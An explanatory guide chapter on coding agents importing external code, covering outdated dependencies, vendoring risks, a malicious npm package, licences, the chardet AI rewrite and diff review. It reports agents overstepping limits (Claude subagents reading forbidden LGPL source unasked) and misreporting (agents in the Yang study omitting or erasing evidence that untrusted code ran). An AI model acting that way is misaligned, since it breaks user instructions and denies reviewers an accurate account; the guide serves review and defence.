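Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested agents that could look versions up. Their 60 tasks, such as setting up a Python project for numerical calculations, covered six package systems and named no packages. Each agent tried each task three times. Among runs where the agent declared the expected package, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 42 of 146 (29%), and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 54 of 139 (39%). A version counted as outdated if the declaration excluded the newest release, whether or not the chosen version had a flaw.

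Most of these cases came from GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automated jobs. It has no command that looks up and installs the newest version of an action, and both agents wrote old version numbers in all 30 runs. Without those runs, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. On npm and PyPI, neither agent declared an outdated version of the expected package. They mostly used commands such as "npm install", which fetch the newest release by default. The problem that Wang and colleagues found in Python therefore largely disappears when the agent lets the installation tool choose the version.

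YUL, the tool that Sharma and colleagues built, makes this lookup compulsory. It works through a hook in the agent's software.

1. The agent tries to write a manifest or run an installation command that names a version.
2. YUL intercepts the attempt and finds the newest release of each named package in its registry.
3. If a declaration excludes that release, or the package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the attempt and explains what to change.
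4. The agent tries again, and YUL repeats the check.

With YUL installed, Opus corrected 39 of its 42 outdated choices (93%), and DeepSeek corrected 52 of 54 (96%). In its two failures, DeepSeek rejected YUL's advice because it did not recognise the newer versions. Its reasoning included "v7 doesn't exist" and flagged a possible prompt injection. Claude Code instructs its model to treat hook messages as coming from the user, and Opus did not flag any as a possible injection. Two of the three Opus failures came from a part of a Rust manifest that YUL did not read. In the third, the agent kept an older version for compatibility.

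YUL does not guarantee against outdated dependencies, although Sharma and colleagues describe it that way. It has failed in some cases, and a permitted range of versions can still lead to an older one being installed. YUL also checks only the dependencies declared in the manifest, not the full dependency tree.

A more serious problem is that the newest release may be malicious. If an attacker takes over a real package, as happened with Axios, YUL could direct an agent to the attacker's version until the registry removes it. Some teams wait several days before accepting a new release, so that others have time to find malware. Sharma and colleagues correctly object that waiting leaves known flaws in place for longer. A sensible rule would make an exception for releases that fix a published flaw, but someone would still have to check that the fix is genuine.

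### What does copying the source change?

Vendoring the calendar code lets the team read every line and protects them from later malicious releases upstream. Having the copy in the repository also doesn't by itself run an install script.

Many security tools look for dependencies only in manifests and lockfiles, then compare the listed names and versions with a database of known flaws. Copied files are not listed there, so a tool may report no known flaws in a project that contains a vulnerable file. Programs that propose package updates do not cover copied files either, so a team member or an agent has to notice the flaw and copy in the fix.

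*File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) used World of Code, a huge archive of public repositories, to measure how often projects record the origin of code they copy. In a sample of commits, only 10.5% of vendored copies came with a record of where the code had come from, and 2.3% had a recorded version. These are minimum figures, because the detector could miss a record elsewhere in the project. Without a recorded version, a team that hears of an upstream flaw may not be able to tell whether its copy has it.

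The researchers then searched the full archive for exact copies of files with known flaws. They found 17,314 commits that copied such a file, and 88% of these were vendored code. Where they could observe both the upstream fix and a later change to the copy, the median delay between the two was 640 days. The median leaves out copies that nobody ever changed.

For the vendored copies, He and colleagues could confirm that 44% eventually received the exact repaired file. Even if every later edit to a vulnerable file counts as a repair, the figure rises only to 83%, which leaves about one copy in six with the flaw. The search required identical files, so it would have missed any copy that someone had already adapted, as an agent often does when it ports a feature.

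PointCloudLibrary, a project for processing three-dimensional data, contained code copied from the compression library zlib. The code had a flaw that zlib's maintainers had fixed in the original, but the copy remained unpatched for nearly nine years.

Some of the 17,314 copies were probably made before anyone knew of the flaw, and not every vulnerable file is dangerous in the project that copied it. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025) examines flaws in forks, which are separately maintained copies of whole repositories. The maintainer of a Linux fork for ARM processors explained in the study that flaws specific to x86, a different processor type, don't affect the fork even when the vulnerable code is still there. The study also found many flaws that would have been easy to fix, but the projects lacked people to do the work.

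Installed packages, like copied code, often go without updates. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kula and colleagues in which 81.5% of the systems examined kept outdated dependencies. But a tool can list an installed package as outdated or vulnerable and suggest a replacement, while a team with copied code first has to discover that it has a dependency.

### Is proven code a safer import?

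Songpetchmongkol and colleagues defend copying features from existing programs as an alternative to using libraries or generating new code. They argue that a library can expose thousands of projects to one flaw and often contains features that a project doesn't need, while code from a language model may look right but fail in unusual cases. In their view, a feature copied from a program with years of production use should avoid these problems.

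The argument works best for small pieces of code. If the booking team needs only a function that lists every second Tuesday, copying it could spare the project a large tree of packages. The function may itself need some of those packages, but an agent can check that before copying it. After years of use, someone has probably also found the function's ordinary bugs, such as a missing leap day.

Production use is less likely to reveal security flaws than visible bugs. Users report wrong dates because they see them, but they rarely send a program the deliberately malformed input that an attacker would. Every vulnerable file in He and colleagues' search came from a project that had published it and only later fixed the flaw. The zlib code in PointCloudLibrary had been used heavily, but the copy was not fixed as a result.

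Code can also rely on conditions that its original program guaranteed. The calendar project might check the length of each date rule before it calls the function. If the agent copies the function without the check, a very long rule could overload the booking application, even though the function itself is unchanged. The team should therefore look at the upstream code that calls the function as well as the function itself.

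Copying a short date calculation is often reasonable, especially if the team records its source and version. But copying is a poor way to import a large component that reads untrusted files, such as a full calendar-file reader. New flaws are more likely in that kind of code, and the team would need to track upstream fixes for as long as it used the copy.

A flaw in copied code may also spread to other parts of the project. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested whether agents imitate insecure code already in a repository. They removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. Each task had two otherwise identical versions. In one, similar code elsewhere in the project contained a safety check, such as a test that data fits in the available memory. In the other, that check was missing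 or weaker.

Across 20 such pairs, the share of secure results averaged 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. The agents included recent ones running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The effect in everyday work is probably smaller, because the researchers chose places where a serious memory error was known to be possible. In a separate test with 96 web applications, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4 points compared with having no neighbours.

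The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases when Sun and colleagues asked them to review their own insecure code. In 76.5% of cases, the agents' explanation for writing it that way was that they had followed code elsewhere in the project. Warnings about existing code reduced the imitation but did not stop it. An agent can read vendored files like any others, although the experiments did not specifically use them. If the booking team later repairs its copy of the calendar code, it should also check the code agents have written since the import.

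### When the package differs from the repository

Combining the two methods, by reading the public repository and then installing the package from the registry, works only if the repository and the package contain the same code. The npm package codexui-android shows how badly this can go wrong.

One package provides a web interface for controlling Codex from another device. It worked as advertised and had a public, active GitHub repository. *Legitimate-Looking Codex Remote UI Secretly Steals Your AI Tokens* (Eriksen, May 2026) reported that the published package also contained code that stole the user's Codex login, and that this code had never appeared on GitHub. Eriksen gives about 27,000 downloads a week and The Hacker News (2026) gives more than 29,000, but neither figure measures how many people lost their credentials.

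One npm package had been available for about a month before it became malicious. From then on, each time the program started, it looked for the file where Codex keeps its login tokens and sent the whole file to a server. The server's address began with "sentry", as did the address for the package's legitimate error reports. One of the tokens let an attacker keep using the account without the password. Blocking install scripts would not have prevented the theft, because it happened when the program ran.

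Hackread's *27,000-Download Codex UI Tool Secretly Stole OpenAI Refresh Tokens* (2026) reports that Aikido shared the findings on 27 May, about a month after the theft began. Two Android apps from the same publisher also installed the package without pinning a version, so they fetched the newest version on npm. TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads* reports that one of the apps had more than 50,000 downloads.

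It isn't certain who added the malicious code. Eriksen reports that the author first claimed in a comment to have lost access to the npm account, then replaced that comment with one that didn't address the findings. But the server that received the tokens used the name "anyclaw", which also appears in the code of the author's apps, so a takeover by a stranger is less likely.

As with xz, someone who read every commit in the repository would have found nothing wrong. An agent asked to check the package could easily check only the repository too, because source code on GitHub is usually easier to read than the generated files in an npm package. To find the theft, it would have had to download the package and compare it with one built from the repository. Even a legitimate JavaScript package often contains files that its repository doesn't, so the agent would need to explain each difference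 before treating it as harmless. A team that built the tool from the GitHub source would have avoided this theft, but would have had to keep up with the project's security fixes itself.

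## What licence obligations come in with imported code?

Imported code can come with legal conditions even when it has no malware or known flaws. The author of a program normally owns the copyright in it, and other people need permission to copy it, change it or pass it on. An open-source licence gives everyone that permission as long as they meet its conditions. Breaking those conditions produces no error message, so the booking team could violate a licence for years without noticing.

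Copyright law varies between countries, and most of the cases and legal opinions below come from the United States. In this example, the team publishes its booking application on GitHub under the MIT licence.

### Which duties apply, and when?

A permissive licence allows reuse on light conditions. The MIT licence lets people copy, change and sell the software if they include its copyright notice and permission text "in all copies or substantial portions". Apache-2.0 is also permissive, but it requires anyone who passes the code on to mark the files they changed and keep certain notices. It also grants patent rights, which end for anyone who sues claiming that the software infringes their patents.

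A copyleft licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative work (one based on the original) to license it under the same terms. Anyone who distributes a program containing GPL code must license the whole program under the GPL and provide its source. Terms.Law's *Training on open source code* (2025) explains that the LGPL's copyleft is narrower and mainly covers changes to the library itself, so a program under another licence can usually call an LGPL library.

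Code without a licence is more restricted than any of these, although people often assume the opposite. By default, copyright bars anyone else from copying it. GitHub's terms of service let users view a public repository and copy it within GitHub, but not put the code into another product.

Missing licences are common. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 12,180 GitHub repositories that use language models, and nearly 4,700 models and datasets. They found no declared licence for 35.4% of them. The sample covers only one kind of software, so the share for GitHub as a whole could be quite different. They also report licence conflicts in 52% of the supply chains they traced, but they count MIT code that depends on Apache-2.0 material as a conflict. Developers routinely combine the two and can comply by keeping both sets of notices.

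| Licence | Main duty | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Keep the copyright notice and permission text | Copying the code or a substantial part of it |
| Apache-2.0 | Keep the notices, include the licence and mark changed files | Distributing the code |
| LGPL | Provide the library's source, with any changes, under the LGPL | Distributing the library |
| GPL | License the whole program under the GPL and provide its source | Distributing the program |
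| AGPL | The same as the GPL, and also offer the source to network users | Distributing the program, or letting people use a modified version over a network |
| None | Get the owner's permission | Copying the code at all |

Distribution means giving a copy to someone else. As Terms.Law notes, a company can combine GPL code with its own and use the result internally without restriction. It can also run the program on its server for outside customers, because they receive only the program's output. Sending JavaScript to a customer's browser does count as distribution, since the customer then has a copy.

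The AGPL extends the GPL's condition to software offered over a network, according to *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026). If the booking team copied an AGPL file into its application, it would have to offer the application's source to everyone who booked a room, even if it had never given anyone a copy of the software.

### Three imports into an MIT-licensed project

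Suppose the agent copies one file of date arithmetic from the calendar project and deletes the comment at the top to match the host's style. The upstream licence determines what the team has to do about this.

If the file was under the MIT licence, the deleted comment was probably the notice that the licence requires. The omission is easy to overlook because the host uses the same licence, but the host's licence file names only the booking team. The team can fix this without changing the host's licence by restoring the upstream author's notice and the permission text, either in the file or in a list of third-party notices.

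GAIA, AMD's open-source software for running AI agents, includes, for example, a file that AMD simplified and modified from the BlenderMCP project. Debian's *DFSG NEW Queue*, a record of software waiting to enter the Debian version of Linux, gives the file's licence as MIT, lists Siddharth Ahuja and AMD as copyright holders, and links to the original.

Copying the upstream licence text exactly is safer than inserting a standard version. AMD's *License* for part of its ROCm software begins with the MIT heading but adds that AMD grants no rights in audio and video standards such as H.264 and MP3. An agent that recognised the heading and pasted in the standard MIT text would omit that statement.

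If the file came from a GPL-3.0 project, restoring the notice would not be enough. The team distributes the application by publishing it on GitHub, so the GPL requires them to license "the entire work, as a whole" under the GPL. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the GPL, lists the MIT licence as compatible with it, meaning that a GPL program can include MIT code and carry its notice. This doesn't allow GPL code in a program offered only on MIT terms, because those terms would let recipients drop the GPL's copyleft requirement.

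The team has several ways to fix this:

- release the whole application under GPL-3.0, while keeping the MIT notices on its own files;
- remove the file and find or write a replacement;
- ask everyone who owns copyright in the file to allow its use under the MIT licence;
- run the calendar code as a separate program that the application calls.

The last option depends on how separate the programs are. According to the FSF's guidance, programs that communicate through command-line arguments or a network connection are normally separate, but a very close exchange of internal data could make them one work. Removing the file also takes more than a new commit, because the old version stays in the Git history and anyone who clones the repository receives it. Under GPL-3.0, a person who gets a first notice of violation from a copyright holder and fixes the problem within 30 days regains the licence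 permanently.

If the file came from a repository with no licence, the team can ask the owner to add one or give written permission, or it can remove the file. Giving credit or publishing source isn't enough, because the owner has offered no terms. Asking the owner may be quick. In the study by Wang, Chen and colleagues, 61% of the licence-related issues on GitHub closed within a day, although a closed issue doesn't always mean that the owner agreed.

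Two imports can each be acceptable alone but incompatible in the same program. Suppose the team is willing to move to the GPL, and the agent has copied one file under Apache-2.0 and another under GPL-2.0-only, which allows no later version. Version 2 of the GPL forbids anyone who passes the code on from adding restrictions. The FSF regards Apache-2.0's terms on patents and indemnification as additional restrictions, so it considers the licence incompatible with GPL-2.0 but compatible with GPL-3.0. If the second file were instead licensed under "version 2 or any later version", the team could choose version 3 and keep both files. Under version 2 only, they must replace one of the files or get permission from its owners. If the agent reports the licence only as "GPL", the team can't tell whether the two files are compatible.

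### What evidence of the licence survives?

The registry entry for an installed package usually states a licence, and the package normally contains the full text. Licence notices can still be lost when a team prepares a web application for release, because a build tool often merges all the packages into one file and strips out comments. The team needs to make sure the notices are included with the release.

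Vendored code may keep its notices if the agent copies a whole folder, including the licence file. If the agent copies a single file, it may leave the licence in the upstream repository's top folder. A port has a notice only if the agent adds one. Code reproduced from a model's training data usually has no notice, so the team may not know there is a licence to look for.

An agent can also tell the user which licence applies. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) warns of "false compliance" when developers rely on unsupported statements instead of checking the repository, its licence file, the notice in the source file or its SPDX identifier. SPDX is a standard for recording licence information, and its short names, such as "GPL-2.0-only", identify the exact licence version.

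A repository's main licence may not apply to every file in it. Most of GAIA is under the MIT licence, but Debian's record lists a web page inside it that belongs to the Blender Foundation and is under CC BY-SA 4.0. Under that licence, anyone who shares an adapted version must use the same terms. An agent that read only the repository's main licence and copied that page would record the wrong terms.

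### When does a rewrite stop being a copy?

Copyright protects the way a program is written, but not the task it performs. If two programmers independently write a function that lists every second Tuesday, neither owes the other anything, even if the results look alike. But a programmer who takes an existing function and renames its variables is still using the original, and the same is generally true of a translation into another programming language. Corbet (2026) points out in *The relicensing of chardet* that a translation into Lisp would share little text with its source, but most people would agree that it derives from the original.

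Many ports fall between these cases. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) describes a spectrum on which literal copying remains an infringement, while reimplementations occupy a "murky zone". This is partly because copyright can protect a program's structure and parts of its interface, as well as its exact text. The article gives the example of PhotoCraft, a reimplementation of Photoshop that might infringe because it copies parts of Photoshop's interface, wherever its code came from.

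The traditional way to avoid such arguments is a clean room. One team studies the original program and writes a description of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the source code, writes a new program from the description, so any similarities must come from the description or the task itself. Compaq used this method in 1982 to reproduce the BIOS, the start-up software of IBM's personal computer.

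A coding agent makes that separation hard to maintain. *A Low Similarity Score* notes that the agent writing the new code can read the original if it is public or in the working folder. Even if the folder is empty, the model may have learned the original during training.

According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), Anthropic accidentally exposed about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code in an npm release in March 2026, and within 48 hours people had published reimplementations written with AI. Anthropic's takedown requests removed direct copies but not the rewrites, which remained on decentralised platforms outside US jurisdiction. Their continued availability doesn't settle whether they were lawful. The review also reports that no court has ruled on whether a program counts as independent creation when an AI system received the original as input.

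### The chardet rewrite

The fullest public record of such a rewrite comes from chardet, a Python library that detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by porting C++ code from Mozilla, and it was licensed under the LGPL. Pilgrim left the public internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard became the library's maintainer in 2012. Blanchard says it is downloaded more than 130 million times a month.

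In 2015 Python's developers considered adding chardet to the standard library, which comes with every copy of Python, but chardet's LGPL licence was an obstacle. Blanchard couldn't change the licence alone. Debian's copyright record for the older code names Netscape, Mozilla, Pilgrim, Ian Cordasco and Blanchard. Netscape and Mozilla are listed even though their code was in another language, because copyright survives translation.

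In early March 2026, Blanchard released chardet 7.0.0 under the MIT licence, with the same name and public functions. He called it a ground-up rewrite. He had produced it with Claude Code in five days, and it was 41 times faster than the previous version.

On 4 March Pilgrim reappeared and opened a public complaint titled "No right to relicense this project". He argued that modified LGPL code must stay under the LGPL, and that the claim of a complete rewrite was irrelevant because the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the original. He added that using "a fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights.

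Blanchard agreed that he had not used a clean room, but argued that a clean room is only a way to ensure that new code doesn't derive from old code, and that he could show this by measuring the code itself. In his first reply, quoted in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026), he said he had started in an empty repository with no access to the old source, and had told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code.

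He later went through the session transcripts and published a more complicated account. Blanchard, in *chardet rewrite controversy*, lists each time that Claude tried to read the old code or succeeded:

- On 25 February, one of Claude's subagents (helpers that it starts for part of a task) tried to list the files in his copy of the old project, and he refused permission.
- On the same day, he told Claude to consult three of the old files for data and for ways of preparing it. He had written nearly all of their contents.
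- On 26 February, Claude read another file in two old versions to see how to call their functions in a speed comparison.
- On 27 February, subagents read all 567 lines of universaldetector.py, a central file in version 6.0.0. He hadn't asked them to.

The last of these is the most serious. Blanchard says the new detection code was already finished and that Claude was working only on options that had to behave as before. He also points out that Git attributes 510 of the 567 lines to him and 32 to Pilgrim. But Git credits a line to the person who last changed it, so those 510 lines may include older code that Blanchard had revised. He also accepts that the file contained structures that came from Mozilla.

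Claude had also learned about chardet in training. When Blanchard asked it to describe the old program without looking anything up, it explained the main design in detail, including how the parts passed text between them. It also made mistakes, such as leaving out several components and inventing names for values that had none. Blanchard takes these errors as a sign that the model could not reliably reproduce the source. That seems fair for the source as a whole, though a model can get one part of a program wrong and still reproduce another.

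### What do the similarity figures show?

Blanchard used JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores formatting and variable names, to compare versions of chardet. His first reply gave a maximum similarity of 1.29% between version 7.0.0 and the previous release, and his later article gave 1.30%. He also reported a figure of 0.04%, which is an average.

| Versions compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
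|---|---|---|
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

The first row shows why the averages are of little use here. Version 6.0.0 kept the old detection code, and Blanchard accepts that it was still a derivative under the LGPL, but its average was only 3.30% because the release added a huge amount of other material. The maximum is more informative, and the 1.30% for 7.0.0 is very low. The only three matching passages JPlag found between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 were routine import statements, the set-up of a command-line tool and a false match between two lists of short values.

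A second detector, Copydetect, compared the programs file by file. The highest similarity it found was 59%, for a three-line start-up file that almost any Python package would have. It also found that both versions counted empty bytes in a similar way and contained a similar table of equivalent encodings. Blanchard says the task and the facts about encodings dictate these similarities.

His third measure was Git's record of who wrote each line. It attributes all 3,931 lines of version 7.0.0 to Blanchard and none to Pilgrim, although Claude wrote the code. The search also looked for lines copied from other files, so its result is some evidence against direct copying, but it can't detect paraphrased code.

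Together, these results are good evidence that version 7.0.0 contains no substantial literal copying. They can't show that Claude wrote it independently, because a thorough rewrite of an existing program would also be expected to score low. Detectors rarely recognised the *Launder-Bench* rewrites, even though all of them derived from real repositories, and Hu and colleagues warn that low scores don't establish independent authorship or justify ignoring the source's licence.

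Blanchard therefore also compared the two designs, which bears more directly on the legal question. He cites a test from a 1992 US case, *Computer Associates v. Altai*. Under this test, a court divides a program into levels, from its overall purpose down to individual lines of code. It sets aside anything copyright doesn't protect, such as ideas, standard techniques and features the task requires. Then it compares what remains with the other program.

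The old chardet ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each keeping its own score as it read the text. The new version passes the text through twelve stages in sequence, each of which gives an answer or narrows the list of possible encodings. Blanchard adds that encoding detectors from Google and others use many of the same general techniques as version 7. The difference in structure is the strongest part of his argument, because renaming variables or reordering statements would not produce it. But he is a party to the dispute, and no judge has applied the test to chardet.

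### How did others respond?

Richard Fontana, a co-author of GPL-3.0 and LGPL-3.0, said he saw no current basis for requiring version 7.0.0 to use the LGPL. To his knowledge, nobody had identified protected material from earlier versions in the new one, or put forward another workable theory of how the release broke the licence. He added that this wasn't legal advice and that he wouldn't have chosen the MIT licence. His view depends on what people had found by late March, so it could change if someone identified a protected passage.

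Heather Meeker, a lawyer who specialises in open-source licensing, thinks Fontana is probably right about copyright. In *The Chardet Controversy*, she calls the rewrite one of the more conscientious clean-room efforts she has seen. She argues that an AI system can help by acting as a neutral party between the person who knows the old code and the new program. This is less convincing if the model was trained on the old code, because, as *Cheap Reverse Engineering* points out, it could then bring protected material into an otherwise clean process.

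Meeker doubts that many teams should copy Blanchard's method. A rewrite made only to avoid copyleft creates a separate version of the project, which somebody has to maintain and persuade others to trust. She thinks this is almost always more expensive than complying with the licence. Chardet was unusual because the rewrite also made the program faster and more accurate.

Much of the anger concerned the name. Corbet suggests that a new package with the same functions and a different name would have caused far less fuss. Blanchard says he kept the name so that users would get the improvements with their next update. Keeping the name also means that some users will have moved from an undisputed licence to a disputed one through a routine version change. Meeker treats the name as mainly a trademark question, separate from copyright, and suggests that Blanchard may effectively control the name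 after so many years as maintainer.

Blanchard later changed the licence again, from MIT to 0BSD, which doesn't even require a notice. He did this to avoid doubts about whether anyone can own copyright in AI-written code. Meeker says those doubts are irrelevant to the dispute with Pilgrim. Whether Blanchard owns the new code is a separate question from whether it infringes the old code.

Blanchard and Meeker describe no lawsuit over the release. No court has decided whether an AI rewrite made from the original source is a derivative work, whether a model's training on a program rules out a clean-room claim, or how much it matters that an agent read part of the old code during the rewrite. Blanchard cites earlier decisions on reverse engineering and on Google's reuse of parts of Java, but he acknowledges that none of them involved an AI system, so a team that follows his approach is relying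 on informed opinion.

### What has *Doe v. GitHub* decided?

In the best-known lawsuit over code-generating models, programmers who had published code on GitHub sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex. They alleged that the tools sometimes reproduce their code without the names, copyright notices and licence terms that came with it. On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them on one part of the case in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*.

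That part concerned the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids intentionally removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name or licence terms. According to National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules*, the programmers probably chose this claim because damages can reach $25,000 per violation.

The court accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of having their code reproduced. But it dismissed the claim because the programmers themselves had described Copilot as learning statistical patterns and using them to generate new code. The court reasoned that the new code had never contained the notice, so Copilot had not removed it.

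The lower court had dismissed the claim because the output wasn't identical to the original. National Law Review's *DMCA Requirements for CMI Removal Not Always Met in AI Code Writing* explains that the appeals court rejected that reasoning. A person who copies a whole work and removes the notice can't escape the law by making a few cosmetic changes. The court also contrasted Copilot with a search engine that retrieves stored copies.

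This contrast matters for coding agents because they do both. An agent that writes a date function from what its model has learned resembles the Copilot described in the complaint. An agent that downloads the calendar file, deletes its notice and saves it in the host project is much closer to someone removing information from an existing copy. In that case the ruling is little help to the booking team, although a claimant would still have to prove intent.

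The decision is also narrower than some headlines suggest. The court expressly did not decide whether Copilot's output infringes copyright. It refused to consider whether the companies had unlawfully removed notices before training, because the programmers had given up that argument in the lower court. Their breach-of-contract claims are still pending in the lower court, according to the National Law Review. A&O Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Finds LLM Coding Agent Outputs Did Not Violate Digital Millenium* (2026), published on 30 October, reports no later change.

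### Can software find the source and licence of generated code?

If generated code has no notice, a team can look for a likely source with *CodeGenLink*, which uses a language model to search the web from inside a code editor. It compares the code on each page with the generated code and discards weak matches. It then looks for a licence for each remaining match. For a repository, it checks the repository's details and then its licence file. For other websites, it checks the site's terms or the text of the page.

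Its developers tested it on 101 tasks from one collection and 100 from another, in Java and Python. They chose the 101 because earlier work had found at least one relevant link for each, so that part of the test is easier than normal use.

| | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 101 | 100 |
| Links found | 278 | 263 |
| Links that reviewers rated highly relevant | 29 | 14 |
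| Code samples with such a link | 26 | 11 |
| Links for which the tool gave a licence | 109 | 131 |
| Correct licences among these | 103 | 120 |

Before filtering, most of the tool's links were of little use. The best filter checked for duplicated passages. At its loosest setting, 88% of the remaining links in the first collection were relevant, and at its strictest, all of them were. But a stricter filter also discards more possible sources. The developers couldn't measure how many true sources the tool missed, because nobody has a complete list of where generated code comes from.

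When the tool gave a licence, it was right 93% of the time across both collections. It gave one for only 44% of the links, and many of the others were blog posts or tutorials with no clear terms. Some of its mistakes came from reading the licence of the web page instead of the licence of the code. It also can't tell which version came first, so a matching page might contain AI-generated code. A match therefore gives a reviewer something to investigate, but finding no match is weak evidence that the code has no source.

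### Do agents respect licences when they have a choice?

No published 2026 study appears to measure how often coding agents follow licences when they copy code. The nearest equivalent, *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026), tested 11 models on choosing images for websites, merchandise and investor presentations. Each task could be done with US National Park Service pictures that anyone may use, but the agents could also choose similar pictures from a commercial library. An agent could tell them apart only by opening a separate record and reading the copyright notice.

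Agents and people chose restricted pictures at similar rates when the request didn't mention copyright, but agents were less reliable than people at respecting intellectual property when told to. The open-weights models (those anyone can download) did worse when told to hurry or not to worry about licences.

An agent working in a repository faces a similar choice, because the code it needs is in one file and the licence is often in another. But software licences have more complicated conditions than "free to use" or "restricted", and the models date from December 2025 or earlier. The result is a reason to test coding agents, but it isn't a measure of their failure rate.

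Maintainers reject some agents' work on legal grounds. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected pull requests from agents into categories, one of which covers licence and ownership problems. In the example it quotes, a maintainer asked for a signed contributor agreement, in which a contributor typically confirms that they have the right to submit the code. An agent can't give that assurance, so a person has to know where the code came from.

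### A licence gate inside an agent

A tool can check the licence most easily while the agent still has the source repository open. AMD's GAIA project has written a gate that does this for its planned coding agent. In *feat(coder): Phases 9+10*, the developer kovtcharov (2026) says the gate is meant to keep GPL code from entering an MIT-licensed repository unnoticed.

The gate blocks source code under the GPL, AGPL or LGPL. It also blocks code under the SSPL and BUSL, which make source code public but restrict some commercial uses. If the licence is compatible, the agent can copy the code, and the gate adds a line recording the repository, the exact commit and the licence, as well as an entry in a file of third-party notices. In the booking example, the gate would add the missing MIT notice and keep the GPL file out of the diff.

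The developers merged the code into a development branch on 20 April 2026 but had not yet connected it to the command line, so people were not using the feature. Its rule is also stricter than the licences require. For instance, it refuses all LGPL code, including some libraries that an MIT project could lawfully use. That is a sensible default for an agent working unattended, because a person can always approve an exception.

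Besides blocking forbidden licences, a gate of this kind has to refuse repositories with no licence and check individual files, since a repository like GAIA's can contain material under other terms. It cannot detect when an upstream project has copied GPL code and labelled it MIT. GitHub now offers licence checks on new dependencies in pull requests, but these cover only packages. Neither kind of check works when the model writes code from memory, because there is no source to look up.

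## What does a diff show of imported code, and what does it leave out?

The booking team's reviewer will usually see the calendar code in a pull request, after the agent has finished. The diff shows some of what matters about the import but leaves out a good deal.

### A diff from one import

Suppose the agent copied the code for repeating dates, installed a time-zone package that the code needs, and edited the script that builds the application. In the shortened, invented diff below, a plus sign marks an added line, a minus sign marks a removed line, and unmarked lines are unchanged.

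```diff
package.json
   "dependencies": {
+    "example-timezones": "^3.2.0",

package-lock.json
+    "node_modules/example-timezones": {
+      "version": "3.2.4",
+      "integrity": "sha512-Qk1v...",
+      "dependencies": { "example-tzdata": "^1.0.0" }
+    },
+    "node_modules/example-tzdata": {
+      "version": "1.0.9",
+      "integrity": "sha512-p8Zr...",
+      "hasInstallScript": true
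+    },

vendor/calendar/expand.js (new file)
+export function expandRule(rule, until) {
+  const dates = [];
+  ...

scripts/build.sh
-npm test
+npm test || true
+node vendor/calendar/prepare.js
 npm run bundle
```

The line in package.json, the manifest, shows which package the agent requested. The caret before the version number also allows later 3.x releases. The reviewer can ask whether the feature needs this package at all.

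The lockfile shows which exact versions the agent installed and what else came with them. Here the first package depends on a second, example-tzdata, which has an install script. That script may already have run on the machine where the agent worked. The "integrity" value is a fingerprint of the package's archive. It lets npm refuse a different archive next time, but it isn't evidence that the original archive was safe.

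The copied file is the only outside code that the reviewer can read in the diff. Because the file is new, every line has a plus sign, whether the agent copied it unchanged from upstream or edited it.

The edit to the build script is the shortest part and probably the most urgent. Adding "|| true" lets the build continue when the tests fail. The next line runs prepare.js, a program from the copied folder, every time someone builds the application. A reviewer should ask what that program does and why date arithmetic needs it.

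### What never enters the diff

The two time-zone packages might contain thousands of lines, none of which are in the diff. To read them, the reviewer has to download the archives that the lockfile identifies. A reviewer who read codexui-android's public repository instead of its archive would have missed the theft in that package.

An ordinary diff shows little more about a binary file than that it was added or changed, which helped the xz attacker hide code in test data. Google's *Get the Code*, part of the company's rules for bringing in outside software, strongly discourages binary libraries, partly because a team can't verify their source.

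If prepare.js downloads and runs code, as the setup script in 0DIN's demonstration did, the reviewer can see the download command but not the downloaded code.

The diff also doesn't show where copied lines came from. Git records who committed them, so thousands of lines written by the calendar project's authors can appear as the agent's work.

A diff compares two states of the project's files. It doesn't record the commands that ran in between, the passwords a program read, or a file the agent created and then deleted. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, tested how much evidence of such events survives. They gave agents running 15 different models a routine data task in a folder with a planted file that could run untrusted code during ordinary work. The planted code only wrote a harmless marker. It ran in 62 of 90 trials,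 and in 49 of those the agent's final report didn't mention the problem. In ten, the agent had deleted or overwritten the marker, so the final files no longer showed what had happened.

The researchers could tell because a monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the files. They used a minimal agent program and only six trials per model, so the rates may not carry over to commercial products. But a reviewer with only the diff is in a worse position than someone inspecting the final folder, because the diff omits files that Git ignores.

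### How GitHub displays large and generated files

GitHub may not show a reviewer all the code in a diff. According to GitHub's *Repository limits*, a pull request can display at most 20,000 lines or 1 MB of changes, and GitHub automatically loads only 400 lines and 20 KB for a single file. An import of 3,000 lines is within the overall limit, but if one of the copied files has 1,500 lines, the reviewer has to load the rest of that file manually. If an import exceeds the overall limit, the reviewer would need to use Git on their own machine to see all of it.

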